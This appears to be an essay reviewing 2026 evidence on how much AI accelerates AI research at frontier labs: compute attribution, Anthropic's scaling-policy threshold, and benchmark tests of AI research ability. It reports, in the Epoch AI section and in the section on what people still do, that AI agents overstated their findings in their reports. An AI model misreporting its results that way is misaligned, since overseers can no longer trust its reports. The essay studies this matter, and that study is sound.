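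Figures that OpenAI published on its own researchers in November 2026 give another reason for caution. A forum user discusses them in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026). The researchers' use of tokens had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. The user takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because a company with models nearly as good as Anthropic's ought to show a similar acceleration. That inference is too quick, since better experiments could speed up research even if researchers ran fewer of them. But the difference between the growth in code and in experiments does show why code is a poor measure of research. Experiments would also level off if chips, rather than programmers, now limited how many ideas a laboratory could test.

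### Whether more chips explain part of the acceleration

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli attributes much of the speedup to more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses chips for research experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more chips.

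Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive and Anthropic also triples the compute for experiments, research goes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Whenever labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and multiplying that by 55% reduces AI's share to 44%.

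The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips at the same price per chip. But it paid a premium for short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, so it may have expanded its experiments less than it wanted. If AI tripled labour but research compute rose only by a factor of the square root of three (about 1.7), AI's share would be 57%.

Tadepalli's argument also has a timing problem. Anthropic's research compute was growing quickly long before October 2025, and growth at the usual rate cannot explain why progress sped up. The company's total compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier years. The argument works only if research compute grew faster than that trend, either because Anthropic moved chips from other uses to research or because growth picked up in the summer of 2026. The very large third-quarter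 bill makes the second possibility believable, but that growth would have come too late to explain most of the year's speedup.

Knowing how Anthropic divides its chips would help a lot to settle this dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. These figures would be more useful if they went back to 2024, because the dispute is about a change in the rate of growth.

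Part of the disagreement is over what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the reason for the purchase. Tadepalli's split instead gives how much faster research would have gone without the extra chips. That is the figure needed to judge whether better software alone can keep progress accelerating, or whether limits on research compute would slow it down.

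### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra expects researchers to speed up further as models improve, and faster researchers to produce better models sooner. She calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that no obstacle slows progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

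Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will soon do all AI research. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for this, because AI is both better at research than he had realised and improving faster. The other is that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research, even with a fixed stock of chips. Here he changed his mind only moderately, after considering each link in the feedback:

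1. **Better models provide more research labour.** The past year suggests that this link is much stronger than he had thought.
2. **More labour increases the total research effort.** A doubling of the pace without an obvious shortage of chips counts against economists who expected one to appear almost at once. But chips could still run short later, which Davidson always thought more likely.
3. **More effort produces better models.** Some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, seems to have come from good ideas being easier to find than expected.

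His reasoning about the second link depends on Tadepalli being wrong. If Anthropic greatly increased its research compute during the year, the fact that researchers did not run out of chips is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

A rough calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research effort would have to grow by about 15% for each extra point on Epoch AI's index. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year. Even if the whole of Cotra's tenfold gain in labour arrived during that one year, and counted fully as research effort, it would work out at:

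ln(10) ÷ 29 ≈ 8% per point

Reaching 15% would have required a nearly eightyfold gain. This assumes that a point means the same on both indices and that the average for the year is close to the current figure. If most of the gain came with the latest models, the current figure is higher.

### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the acceleration matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's own research is plausibly the cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

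The speedup that Anthropic publicly reported moved closer to that threshold during 2026. In April, when it introduced Mythos Preview, it said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress and was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of that month's risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was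 low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied that, on her reading of METR's assessment, Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

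This wording does not settle the dispute over the past year, because Anthropic can meet its threshold by expecting AI to double its pace, even if it has not yet done so. Still, Anthropic is about to sell shares and has told investors that it expects AI to speed up its research very substantially, and it has seen all the evidence that METR could not publish.

### Testing whether AI can improve a training recipe

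A company's records show the combined effect of people, chips and models, so to find out what AI can do by itself, researchers give it a research problem and compare its results with people's.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Two of the models had no prior exposure to the human method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

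The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people publish the methods that worked and abandon many more that did not. A typical human researcher given a few thousand dollars and the same assignment might also have fallen well short of the published methods. But companies want the rare ideas that succeed, and in this test the models could not produce one on demand.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, from writing the code to running the experiments. The human researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every practical step of a research project and still not produce research that experts accept.

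Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. Working as researchers at Anthropic, the agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they targeted in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each kind of behaviour had a score, and a small model takes little compute to train, so an agent could repeatedly try a method and measure the result. The agents improved part of a training recipe, but the study does not show that the same methods work on the largest models, or that the agents could have identified the ten problems and designed the scores.

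### Why judging ideas is harder

TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), measures whether a model can recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. The model reads two proposals for safety research and chooses the better one, and its choices are compared with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time.

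With so few pairs, the margin of error is wide. If each pair counts once, 60% is about 55 correct choices, and a model that guessed would get that many or more about one time in 26. The true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which is still below the human estimate. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The apparent decline may be noise, but there is no sign that judgement is improving as fast as programming. (Experts also disagree with one another, and their labels could be wrong about which proposal would really have worked.)

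The results fit a pattern that Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes for programming. AI does best on tasks, even very large ones, whose results are easy to check and whose solutions don't need many new ideas. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine also made their gains on tasks where a program could score each attempt. During training, reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever behavior raised the score, and during the work, an agent can make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that scores best.

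Judgement remains important because some ideas are expensive to test. Suppose that one idea in a hundred improves the training recipe. If testing an idea on a small model costs about $170, an agent with no judgement would spend about $17,000 for each success, which is cheap for a frontier developer. But some ideas help only at large scale. If a proper test takes a $125 million training run, the same agent would spend $12.5 billion for each success. A researcher who chose ideas well enough for one in five to succeed would reduce that to $625 million.

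This also explains how AI could double the pace of a company's progress while failing Epoch AI's test. People supply the ideas and judgement, and AI does the engineering that used to take up much of their time. The speed-up is then largest where people have more good ideas than they can carry out. It should shrink as they work through those ideas, unless AI learns to supply ideas as well.

### What people still do

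METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers reported early "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. For now, people choose which problems to work on and decide what counts as an improvement. They also judge which results from small models are likely to hold for large ones, and commit the money for the largest runs. Because agents overstate their findings, someone also has to read their reports sceptically and check their experiments.

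These jobs take up a smaller share of the total work than they used to, but they limit the overall speed when everything else is fast. If a project used to take ten weeks, two of which went on choosing and judging ideas, AI that made the other eight weeks' work instantaneous would speed it up fivefold. To reach Cotra's tenfold, AI would also have to halve the time people spend on judgement. It could do this without having good judgement of its own, for instance by running a quick experiment to answer a question that researchers would once have argued about for days.

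Forecasts of when AI will take over the remaining jobs vary widely. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year. The Redwood Research post puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%. Trends in how much work AI does won't be enough to predict the date if the last jobs to be automated are also the hardest to score. Better evidence would be a model doing as well as people on a test like Epoch AI's, with a training method that nobody had shown it.
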